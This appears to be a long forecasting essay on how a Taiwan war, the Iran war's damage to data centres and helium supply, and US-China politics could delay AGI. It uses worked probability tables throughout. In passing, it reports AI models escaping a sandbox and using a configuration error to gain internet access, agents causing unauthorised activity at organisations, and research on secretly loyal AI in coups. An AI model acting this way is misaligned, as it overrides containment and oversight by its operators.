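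*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates an invasion in November 2026, and the result favours China. The leading American company starts with about nine times the compute of its Chinese rival, but the Chinese company matches the American company's total computation within 23 months of the invasion, or within 15 if the American government doesn't combine its companies' compute. This result depends on an assumption the post doesn't defend. In the text, both countries lose Taiwan's chips, but the code reduces only the American supply and lets Chinese compute keep growing fivefold a year.

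In the stock calculation, the outcome depends heavily on how fast China's compute grows. If the United States started with nine times China's compute and made only a tenth of its planned additions, after two years it would have 11.7 times China's starting compute. China would need to grow its compute 3.4-fold a year to catch up in that time. With fivefold annual growth, it would overtake the United States after about 18 months. But if it could manage only 1.5-fold annual growth without Taiwanese or smuggled chips, it would have 2.25 times its starting compute after two years, and the United States would still have about five times as much as China.

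The lower growth rate seems more plausible at first, since China would lose imports just when it needed its own fabs to expand, and a blockade or embargo could deprive those fabs of foreign materials and parts. The United States would therefore probably still lead after two years, and the longer-term outlook depends on whether the Arizona fabs or SMIC expands faster. Forecasters could track this by comparing how many finished AI chips each country can make without Taiwan, which is a much better indicator than the number of fabs under construction.

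The compute comparison leaves out some possibilities. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, another forum post, describes a scenario in which China takes Taiwan while economic warfare bursts an American investment bubble in AI. A commenter replies that a halt in trade between the United States and China would damage both economies, and that cyberattacks or attacks on power grids would delay AI in both countries. If a blockade ended in a settlement instead of a war, China might obtain technology from TSMC or ASML as well as looser export controls, and AI progress might hardly slow.

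Capturing TSMC looks less promising for Beijing. The machines need constant attention from specialists, many of whom would leave or refuse to cooperate, and ASML would be unlikely to send engineers to repair them.

### Military funding, secrecy and safety work

War also gives governments reasons to speed up AI. They might increase military funding for it, combine the efforts of competing companies and remove legal obstacles to building data centres and power plants. In the first year or two, extra money would buy few additional chips, because the fabs to make them wouldn't have been built yet. The government could get faster results by concentrating the chips the country already had. In the simulation, combining American companies' compute gives the leading project 2.5 times as much as it had before. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that makes up for one year of lost growth and reduces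 the leader's lag from 1.7 years to 0.7. The government can do this only once, and the other companies lose their compute.

Over a longer period, wartime funding could speed up the replacement of Taiwan's output. Rubber is an encouraging precedent. In 1942 Japan's conquests cut off about 90 percent of America's natural rubber supply, and within about three years government-funded plants were meeting most of the country's needs with synthetic rubber. Chips are harder to replace because making them requires one Dutch company's machines and skills that few people outside Taiwan have.

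Secrecy could speed up AI development or slow it down. A national project would let researchers from rival companies share their methods, but they could no longer learn from published work or hire freely from abroad. People outside the project would see fewer new models and test results. They should make their forecasts less certain, because a lack of news could mean either that the project had stalled or that it was going well.

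The forum post on Taiwan war timelines predicts little room for safety research or international coordination if leaders come to see AGI as decisive during a war. Kempkey and colleagues raise a similar concern, that combatants might rush unreliable systems into use. The post also notes that the two countries could sabotage each other enough to delay AGI significantly.

A narrower lead could also leave less time for safety. In *AI 2027*, the American project is far enough ahead to slow down when it discovers that its AI is misaligned. If a war left the American and Chinese projects with roughly equal compute, each would expect to fall behind if it stopped to fix a problem. This argument is weaker if the United States keeps most of its advantage.

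A delay could still help safety researchers by giving them more time. Suppose AGI would have arrived in four years and the war delays it by a year and a half. Total safety effort before AGI would fall only if the war reduced the average yearly effort by more than 27 percent. That could easily happen if governments moved researchers to military work or closed the most capable systems to outside study. A forecaster should estimate the change in safety work separately and not treat every delay as a gain.

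### What the Iran war did

The day after the United States and Israel began their strikes, Iran sent drones against American data centres in the Gulf, according to a Wall Street Journal report that appeared on MSN as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports structural damage, fires and power cuts, as well as damage to a second site in Bahrain in April. In late October Amazon still hadn't restored its services in Bahrain or parts of the Emirates. It had also run out of ways to recover data that Bahraini customers hadn't moved in time.

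*Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions* (Liu and Eadicicco, 2026) quotes a strategist who points out that operators had prepared mainly for cyberattacks, not for drones or missiles. It also notes that attacks on desalination plants could deprive data centres of cooling water. Even so, the damage to computing as a whole was small. Research cited in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) found that by mid-March the war had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres, and that operators had moved the major workloads elsewhere.

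Iran had reasons to attack data centres that were unrelated to a race for AGI. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic damage. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) gives more weight to the American military's use of the same facilities. Both reasons would also apply in a war with China, so forecasters should expect attacks on data centres even if neither government believes in AGI.

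The war affected chipmaking by reducing the supply of helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and find leaks. Qatar makes about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas and ships nearly all of it through the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian strikes damaged Qatar's main gas plant, and the fighting paralysed shipping through the strait. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*, another Wall Street Journal report, says that spot prices more than doubled and that one American supplier told a customer to expect no more than half its usual monthly amount. The damage to the plant cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14 percent, and Qatar expected repairs to take up to five years. Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) reports that an executive at VAT, a Swiss maker of parts for the chip industry, said in March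 that the shortage was already affecting production at his company and others.

Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it had bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). But by July the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) still described the supply chain as in crisis in October. Even so, a forecaster who had simply removed 88 percent of Taiwan's helium in March would have badly overestimated the damage, because buyers found another seller within months.

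Investment held up better than the early headlines suggested. EnterpriseAM reports that construction continued on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf, despite much higher insurance costs and some delays from the closure of the strait. But the Emirates considered spreading a planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country, and by mid-September OpenAI, the campus's intended first tenant, hadn't signed a lease. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June insisted major companies would not withdraw, but the unsigned lease seems better evidence of what companies were thinking. Investors also showed more interest in European data centres, so the war may have moved some projects rather than cancelling them.

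We can't use these results to predict how AI would fare in a war over Taiwan, mainly because Iran damaged places that use chips rather than places that make them. An operator that loses a data centre can order new servers for another country as long as the fabs keep working. If the world lost 5 percent of its installed compute while production continued as planned, growth of 2.5-fold a year would make up the loss in about three weeks. Helium also had other producers, while no company could take over most of TSMC's work within months. And Iran couldn't cut off trade across the Pacific or mount a sustained attack on the American mainland. China might be able to cut off that trade, and it could attempt cyberattacks on the power supplies of American data centres.

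The war gives forecasters better evidence about repairs. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world and had strong reasons to reopen its sites, but it still hadn't fully reopened them more than seven months after a few drone strikes. A fab is far harder to rebuild, so forecasters who expect a bombed one to resume production within a year need a reason to think repairs would go faster.

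## Forecasting political change that would alter AI development

Governments can slow AI, or change who controls it, without fighting a war. They also change laws and trade rules far more often than great powers fight, so forecasters have more evidence to work with. But there are too many possible changes for a forecast to include them all. In November 2026 alone, Democrats won both houses of Congress, voters in many places restricted data centres, and the United States tightened its chip controls days before President Trump visited China.

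### Choosing the variables

A political change belongs in an AI forecast if it is reasonably likely, would alter the pace or control of AI, and is not already implied by another variable. A worldwide ban on computers is too unlikely to include. New rules on AI in political advertising are likely but would hardly affect research. A wartime national AI project would matter a great deal. But if a forecaster has already counted it among the effects of a Taiwan war, they should add only the chance that a government takes control of AI development in peacetime.

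Forecasters can compare possible political changes by multiplying each one's probability by its effect. Suppose a law requiring companies to report accidents has a 60 percent chance of passing and would delay AGI by a month, while a treaty has a 5 percent chance and would delay it by five years. The expected delay is 18 days from the law and three months from the treaty, so the treaty deserves more of the forecaster's time. This comparison covers only the pace of AI. A change that moved AI development from several companies to one government would need a separate variable, even if AGI arrived on the same date.

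Some political changes affect AI development mainly through money. In one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty deter investors from the largest AI projects, and a renewed trade war makes American data centres more expensive to build. A forecaster whose model already includes investment should adjust that variable for the chance of a trade war rather than add another.

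### Leaders and elections

Elections are the easiest political events to forecast because they have known dates, polls and prediction markets. The next American presidential election is in November 2028. Polls taken two years ahead are poor predictors of the winner, so forecasters can start with a market price and give polls more weight in the final months. A state's voting history can also mislead forecasters. For example, Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

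Forecasters may learn little about future AI policy from which party wins an election. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an exit poll in which 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance of a policy under each possible winner. If a strict licensing law is 35 percent likely under a Democratic president and 20 percent likely under a Republican, a forecaster who gave each party an even chance of winning would put the law's probability at 27.5 percent before the election and change that estimate by only 7.5 points after it.

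China has no competitive national elections, but the Communist Party congress due in 2027 should show whether Xi Jinping intends to stay. Leaders can also die in office. Xi is 73 and Trump is 80, and American life tables give men of those ages about a 3 and a 6 percent chance of dying within a year, which implies a 17 percent chance that at least one of them dies within two years. Leaders get excellent medical care, so their actual risk may be closer to half these rates, which would lower the two-year chance to about 9 percent. Even that is high enough to matter, because relations between the two governments depend heavily on these two men. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Trump told Xi in November that they would never have a problem while both were in charge.

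*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise about competition to build advanced AI. The facilitators found that American elections disrupted long-term strategy, while China was generally more consistent. They also found that even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties, so the games are weak evidence of what a real change of president would do.

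### State control and export controls

A government can control AI laboratories to different degrees, from inspecting their models to owning the companies, so a forecast of government control needs a threshold, such as the government deciding which large models a company may train. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, full nationalisation was easier in China, while partnerships between government and companies were easier in the United States.

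American history has a few precedents for the government taking over private companies. It took over the railways in 1917, and President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, but the Supreme Court ruled against him. Both happened during wars, so a forecaster might put the probability of a takeover of the leading AI companies at 2 percent a year in peacetime and 30 percent in the first year of a great-power war.

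The United States has changed its chip export rules every year since 2022, so a forecast of whether they will change again is nearly useless. A better forecast estimates the direction and size of the change, for example a 25 percent chance that China can buy substantially more AI computing power by the end of 2028, a 35 percent chance that it can buy substantially less, and a 40 percent chance of little difference. Changes to export controls affect who leads in AI more than when AGI arrives.

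Forecasters also have to allow for retaliation. The Straits Times reports that China threatened countermeasures after the November curbs, and that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Chipmakers and electronics firms use these minerals, so tighter controls on China could also raise costs for American companies.

### Regulation and backlash

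Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises an analysis by the technology journalist Casey Newton. Voters approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions, and Texas elected a governor who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new ones. Newton points out that companies can build elsewhere. A count of local bans therefore overstates their effect on AI. If the bans covered 10 percent of planned capacity and companies moved three-quarters of that elsewhere, only 2.5 percent of planned capacity would be lost.

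Federal law is harder to escape but also harder to pass. The journalist Shakeel Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a bill regulating the most advanced models in the first months of 2027, and that Trump might even sign it. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections because of the president's veto, the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and disagreements among Democrats. Newton adds that Congress passed no meaningful regulation despite years of argument about social media after 2016.

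A forecaster can estimate the chance of each step toward a law and multiply them. If Congress has a 50 percent chance of passing binding safety standards by the end of 2027, and there is a 40 percent chance that Trump then signs them or Congress overrides his veto, the chance of a law is 20 percent. The social media precedent seems a good reason to stay near that figure, although AI has already caused more alarm among voters of both parties than social media did.

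Regulation may delay the use of AI more than its invention. In *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a longer gap before capable AI spreads through the economy. A forecaster should therefore say whether a law would change the date of AI's invention or the date of its widespread use.

### An agreement to slow down

A treaty has no scheduled date, and its chances depend on what happens first, so forecasters need conditional questions. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of a serious AI incident by the end of 2029. If it happens, the chance that the United States and China agree to limit AI training by then is 20 percent, and if it doesn't, the chance is 4 percent. The overall chance of an agreement is

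(0.25 × 0.20) + (0.75 × 0.04) = 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08

or 8 percent. If an incident occurs, the forecaster can move to about 20 percent, less something for the time already gone. "Serious" needs resolution criteria, such as 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage, and the threshold is difficult to set. OpenAI's agents have caused unauthorised activity at more than 100 organisations, which might not meet either standard but has already affected what the company does.

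Metaculus ran a pair of conditional questions about when AI would be able to develop AI software. Forecasters predicted July 2028 if the United States restricted compute before 2026 and April 2027 if it didn't, a difference of 15 months. Only 12 people took part. The United States imposed no such restriction, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast without scoring it. A restriction's actual effect may also differ from 15 months, because a government is more likely to impose one when AI is advancing quickly.

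Small differences in a question's wording can change the forecast. In Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, forecasters gave a 20 percent chance by 2030 in October 2024. Two months later, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* showed a 35 percent chance that the two countries would sign one before 2030. Governments can sign a treaty without ratifying it, which explains some of the gap, but the two questions probably also had different forecasters. By August 2025 the forecast on the first question was 16 percent, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. All these figures include treaties that only monitor AI, so the chance of one that slows it down must be lower.

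Smaller steps are easier to define. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology describes working with Metaculus to ask professional forecasters how likely various US–China confidence-building measures were to succeed. Such measures reduce the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. Governments may still cheat after reaching an agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that deception was common in their games when players had agreed to slow down. If an agreement is 8 percent likely, and there is a 60 percent chance that both sides would keep it, the chance of an agreement that actually slows AI is about 5 percent.

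### A seizure of power

An unlawful seizure of power is unlikely, but it could decide who controls AI for a very long time. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could do much of the work of these soldiers and officials, so a head of state or company executive could act with very few accomplices. Someone might also train AI systems to be secretly loyal to one person.

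Adam Przeworski and colleagues (2000), in *Democracy and Development*, found no democracy that had fallen at an income per person above Argentina's in 1975, and the United States is much richer than that. But plotters in those countries needed human help, which AGI could replace. A forecaster might therefore estimate the chance of a seizure of power in a leading AI country at 0.1 percent a year before AGI and 1 percent a year afterwards, and treat both figures as guesses.

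An event with a 1 percent chance of delaying AI by three years moves the average forecast date by only 11 days. It should still have its own branch in any forecast of who will control AI, because an average would hide it.

### How events change one another's chances

Political events are rarely independent. In the 1960s the forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis to account for this. A cross-impact table records how each event changes the chance of the others. The table below uses the incident and the agreement from the earlier example and adds a binding American AI law by the end of 2029. The law has a 60 percent chance if there is an incident and a 40 percent chance if there isn't.

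| What the forecaster learns | Chance of an incident | Chance of a US law | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 45% | 8% |
| An incident happens | – | 60% | 20% |
| A law passes | 33% | – | 9% |
| The countries reach an agreement | 63% | 53% | – |

The forecaster can calculate some of the numbers from the others. The chance of both an incident and a law is 0.25 × 0.60, or 15 percent. Dividing that by the 45 percent chance of a law gives a 33 percent chance of an incident given that a law passes. A guess of 20 percent for that cell would have contradicted the rest of the table.

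The 33 percent arises because incidents push Congress to pass laws, not because laws cause incidents. In the table, a law has no direct effect on the agreement, but an agreement is still slightly more likely if a law passes, because an incident makes both more likely. If the forecaster thinks a law would prevent later incidents, they should split the period into years and make a table for each.

The connections matter most for extreme outcomes. If the events were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.9 percent. In this example, the chance is 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.20, or 3 percent, more than three times as high. A forecaster who ignored the connections would underestimate the chance that several political changes slow AI at once.

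In November 2026, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and the political shift in Washington would all strain the improved relations between the United States and China. A forecaster with separate variables for Congress, export controls and an agreement would have needed to revise all three.

### Forecasts that people can act on

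Governments and laboratories read forecasts, and their reactions can make a forecast wrong. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a moratorium on large training runs if nobody publishes a forecast. For every ten points in a published forecast, worried companies make concessions that lower the real chance by five points. Publishing 40 percent would then lower the chance to 20. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954), in "The Predictability of Social Events", showed that an accurate public forecast can still exist if people's reactions are smooth enough. Here it is the value of p for which

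p = 0.40 − 0.5p, so p ≈ 0.27

Nobody knows the size of the reaction this precisely, but forecasters can at least say whether they assume governments and companies will respond to the forecast.

Decision-makers need to know the chance of success if they act. A government deciding whether to propose a treaty shouldn't treat 8 percent as that chance, because most of the other 92 percent may come from futures in which it never proposes one. If it has a 20 percent chance of making a proposal, and a treaty requires one, the chance of success after a proposal is 0.08 / 0.20, or 40 percent. Even that may be too high for a proposal made today, since governments tend to propose treaties when they already expect agreement.

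### The political events of 2026

OpenAI paused its most advanced training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

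Forecasters had thought such pauses unlikely. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* showed a 5 percent chance that one of the three companies would pause all training runs above a certain size before 2026. Traders on Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which copied that question, gave 4 percent in February 2025. That month, a related Manifold market showed a 16 percent chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause its AI capabilities research before 2027.

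The closest match was a market on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed its price at 13 percent in June 2026, about ten weeks before Heath's report. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* rules cover a pause in development or training "on any model" for safety reasons, so OpenAI's August pause appears to qualify.

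An event with a 13 percent chance should happen about one time in eight, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the price was wrong. Vague rules may also have kept the price low. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* quotes a trader who complained in January that companies routinely pause development over safety concerns, in which case the price should have been near 100 percent. Other traders may have thought the rules required a New York Times report of a formal pause. There was also little trading, only about $27,000 by February.

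Failing to predict an 11-day pause at one company would have done little harm to a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The Metaculus question counted a pause of any length, which made it a poor guide to the pace of AI. A stricter question on Manifold required frontier companies to agree not to advance AI capabilities for at least a month, and OpenAI's pauses were much shorter than that. Both pauses followed a failure to contain a model, so a conditional question about the chance of a pause after such a failure would also have helped. Forecasters could then have raised their forecasts of a pause when a containment failure occurred.

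According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight in the White House accord of 29 September, and the administration considered making the accord binding. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that an executive order came with it. A forecasting question about whether the government would "regulate AI" could have caused a dispute, because the companies' promises were voluntary but the order was an official act.

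None of the markets above covered a voluntary accord, although seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. With one such event in the three years from 2023 to 2025, Laplace's rule gives a 40 percent chance of another in 2026. That is probably too high, because the count starts in the year of the event, but even a 20 percent estimate would have been a useful warning.

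CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, to carry out the accord, the companies agreed with officials on 3 December to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Forecasters can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, but a company can meet both without slowing its research.

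The US–China dialogue also began as a modest step. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that it would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent later said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes'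 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* had come fairly close in words. It expected two leaders' meetings in 2026, small economic agreements and no grand bargain. Trump and Xi had met three times by November. The published probabilities mostly concerned stronger commitments than a dialogue:

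| Event | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A major AI company pauses research for safety before 2027 | 13%, June 2026 (Solflare) | OpenAI paused twice |
| A voluntary White House accord | No matching question among these markets | Companies signed on 29 September |
| The US and China agree to restrict frontier research before 2027 | 6%, March 2026 (Manifold) | No such agreement |
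| The official dialogue commits to a shared safety benchmark by the end of 2027 | 25%, May 2026 (Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark*) | Still open |
| The US and China are party to an AI treaty by 2030 | 16%, August 2025 (Metaculus) | Still open |

The 25 percent deserves little weight because it was only the market's starting price, and nobody had traded in it. The 6 percent for a restriction on research looks reasonable so far.

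The dialogue is still some evidence about a later treaty. Suppose a forecaster had given a treaty by 2030 a 10 percent chance, and thought that a dialogue like this one would happen in 90 percent of futures that led to a treaty and in half of those that didn't. The chance of a treaty after the announcement would be

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.09 / 0.54 ≈ 0.17

The new chip curbs and Trump's opposition to global rules are reasons to take back part of that increase.

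## Combining the estimates into one timeline

A forecaster who has a timeline that assumes no war, a yearly chance of war and an estimate of how long a war would delay progress can combine them in a spreadsheet. The effect is usually smaller than people expect. In the example below, a 5 percent yearly risk of a war that sets progress back three years makes the median date of AGI only about eight months later.

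### A worked example

Suppose that without a war, the chance of AGI is 15 percent by the end of 2027, passes 50 percent at the end of 2030, and reaches 63 percent by the end of 2032. War has a 5 percent hazard rate from 2027 onward, the starting point estimated earlier from market prices and the historical record. When a war begins, it delays any unfinished work by three years. That is longer than the one to two and a half years that seemed reasonable for the loss of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs, so the example probably exaggerates the effect. If war and AGI fall in the same year, the war counts as coming first.

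To find the chance of AGI by the end of 2030, the forecaster sorts possible futures by when the first war starts. The extra decimals are included only so readers can check the sum.

| First war | Chance of this | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None by end of 2030 | 81.45% | 50% | 40.73% |
| 2027 | 5.00% | 15% | 0.75% |
| 2028 | 4.75% | 15% | 0.71% |
| 2029 | 4.51% | 30% | 1.35% |
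| 2030 | 4.29% | 42% | 1.80% |
| Total | 100% | | 45.34% |

A war in 2027 delays AI development by three years, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is the same as the peacetime chance by the end of 2027, which is 15 percent. A war in 2029 lowers the 2030 figure less, because it can't affect the 30 percent chance that AGI had already arrived by the end of 2028.

The general formula is

P(T) = S(T) × F(T) + Σ p(w) × max[F(w − 1), F(T − d)]

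Here F(T) is the no-war chance of AGI by the end of year T, S(T) is the chance of no war by then, p(w) is the chance that the first war starts in year w, and d is the delay in years. The sum covers every year w from the first year of risk to T. The formula ignores second wars. Repeating the calculation for other years and hazard rates gives these results:

| AGI by the end of | No war | 2% hazard | 5% hazard | 10% hazard |
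|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| 2028 | 30% | 29% | 28% | 26% |
| 2029 | 42% | 40% | 38% | 34% |
| 2030 | 50% | 48% | 45% | 41% |
| 2031 | 57% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| 2032 | 63% | 61% | 58% | 55% |
| Median moves back by | – | 3 months | 8 months | 15 months |

Counting war as coming first when it falls in the same year as AGI slightly understates AI developers' chances. A war that only cut off new chips probably wouldn't stop a company that was a few months from building AGI. Counting AGI first instead raises the 2030 figure at a 5 percent hazard from 45 to 47 percent.

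Simulation is easier when there are several kinds of event. The forecaster draws a random date for AGI from the timeline that assumes no war, then draws a date for the first war. If the war comes first, they draw a delay and add it to the AGI date. After 10,000 repetitions, the share of runs with AGI by the end of 2030 is the forecast probability of AGI by then. They can add a moratorium or a treaty in the same way, with its own date and delay.

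### Why the median moves so little

A war by the end of 2030 would cut the chance of AGI by then to about 25 percent, but war is unlikely enough that including it lowers the overall forecast by only 4.7 points. The chance of AGI is rising by about 7 points a year at that stage, so the forecast reaches 50 percent about two-thirds of a year later than it would without the risk of war.

The length of the delay also has a limited effect on the median, which depends on how many futures have reached AGI by a given date. Once a war has delayed AGI past that date, a longer delay makes no difference. Even if every war ended AI development permanently, the median in the example would be a year later instead of eight months later. The average date would change far more, which is a good reason to publish the later part of the distribution as well as the median.

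War delays the median more when AGI is further away, because there are more years in which a war could come first. If the chance of AGI without a war rose by only 4 percentage points a year from the start of 2027, the median without a war would be the middle of 2039. The same 5 percent hazard and three-year delay would make it nearly a year and a half later.

The timing of the risk also affects the forecast. In the example, the chance of war by the end of 2030 is 18.5 percent. The chance of AGI by then would be 43.5 percent if all of that risk fell in 2027, and 48.5 percent if it all fell in 2030. A forecaster who agrees with US officials that an invasion before 2028 is unlikely should therefore expect a smaller shift than the table shows, unless they also raise the risk for later years.

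None of this settles how much attention war deserves, since that also depends on what people could do about it.

### The 2043 estimate

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders treated war as one factor in a product of ten probabilities. Each was their estimate of the chance that one step would succeed if the earlier ones did. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose strict definition of AGI required AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less.

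| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A massive increase in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
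| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that war would not derail transformative AGI at 70 percent. Drawing on published forecasts, they estimated a 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042, given that the world was otherwise on course for transformative AGI. They judged that about three-quarters of such wars would delay its arrival past the deadline, which gives a 30 percent chance of derailment. Their main example is an invasion of Taiwan, which they expected to drastically reduce TSMC's output of AI chips for many years.

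A 40 percent chance over 20 years is about 2.5 percent a year, half the rate in the example above. War has a large effect in their estimate because AI barely meets the deadline even in the futures where it succeeds, so a delay of a few years is usually enough to miss it. When a reader asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3 percent, more than seven times the figure for 2043. Because the probability rises so steeply over time, a few years' delay removes a large share of it.

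Without the war factor, the estimate rises from 0.4 to about 0.57 percent, and without any of the five derailments it is still only 1.1 percent. These changes are large in proportion but small in absolute terms, so someone who thinks 0.4 percent is far too low must disagree mainly with the first five steps.

The 70 percent also applies only to a 2043 deadline. A forecaster can't apply a war factor estimated for one date to another, because the factor changes with the deadline. In the worked example, the equivalent factor (the chance of AGI with war divided by the chance without) is 0.95 for 2027, falls to 0.91 for 2030 and rises to 0.93 by 2032 as developers finish work that the early wars delayed.

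The 2043 estimate is now mostly of historical interest. It dates from June 2023, before the progress that led many forecasters to expect AGI around 2030, and its definition of AGI is much stricter than theirs. Even then, the paper gave 41 percent for 2100. Its method is worth studying because people still combine risks this way.

### Objections to long products

The usual objection is what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him an even chance at each, or about 2 percent overall, but Trump won the nomination.

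Multiplying the probabilities is valid if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Critics of the 2043 estimate argued that it meets neither condition.

Some steps may not be necessary, because better algorithms can compensate for fewer chips, and cheap computing for inefficient algorithms. One critic compared this to adding up five uncertain quantities. The total can be above its average even if some of the five are below theirs, so multiplying the chances that each one is above average greatly underestimates the chance that the total is.

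Conditioning on earlier steps is also hard. The war estimate is conditional on a massive increase in chip production, which would probably mean many more fabs outside Taiwan, so losing Taiwan would do less damage. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the war figure might rely too much on where fabs are today.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the general objection and replied that their steps were broad enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that some of their conditional probabilities were much higher than their unconditional ones. For example, without assuming the earlier steps, they would have put the probability of the increase in chip and power production well below 46 percent. They also challenged critics to supply their own numbers, which is reasonable but doesn't help a critic who thinks they chose the wrong steps.

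For war, the branch method avoids most of these problems. It gives AGI a lower chance in futures with a war and lets that chance recover over time, rather than treating peace as a requirement for AGI.

### Four errors to check for

Forecasters can count war twice. If the 50 percent for 2030 came from a Metaculus question, it may already allow for war. Suppose the true no-war figure is 50 percent and Metaculus forecasters have correctly lowered it to 45. Someone who mistakes the 45 for a no-war figure and applies the 5 percent hazard again will get 41 percent, as if the hazard were 10 percent. Forecasters can check for this by setting the chance of war to zero and asking whether the result is a forecast for a peaceful world. If they can't tell, they should calculate the answer both ways and publish the range.

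Extrapolating a trend can also count shocks twice. Growth in AI compute since 2010 already reflects the pandemic, the chip shortage that followed and several rounds of export controls. A forecaster who extends that trend has included shocks of that size and should lower the projection only for larger ones, such as the loss of Taiwan's fabs.

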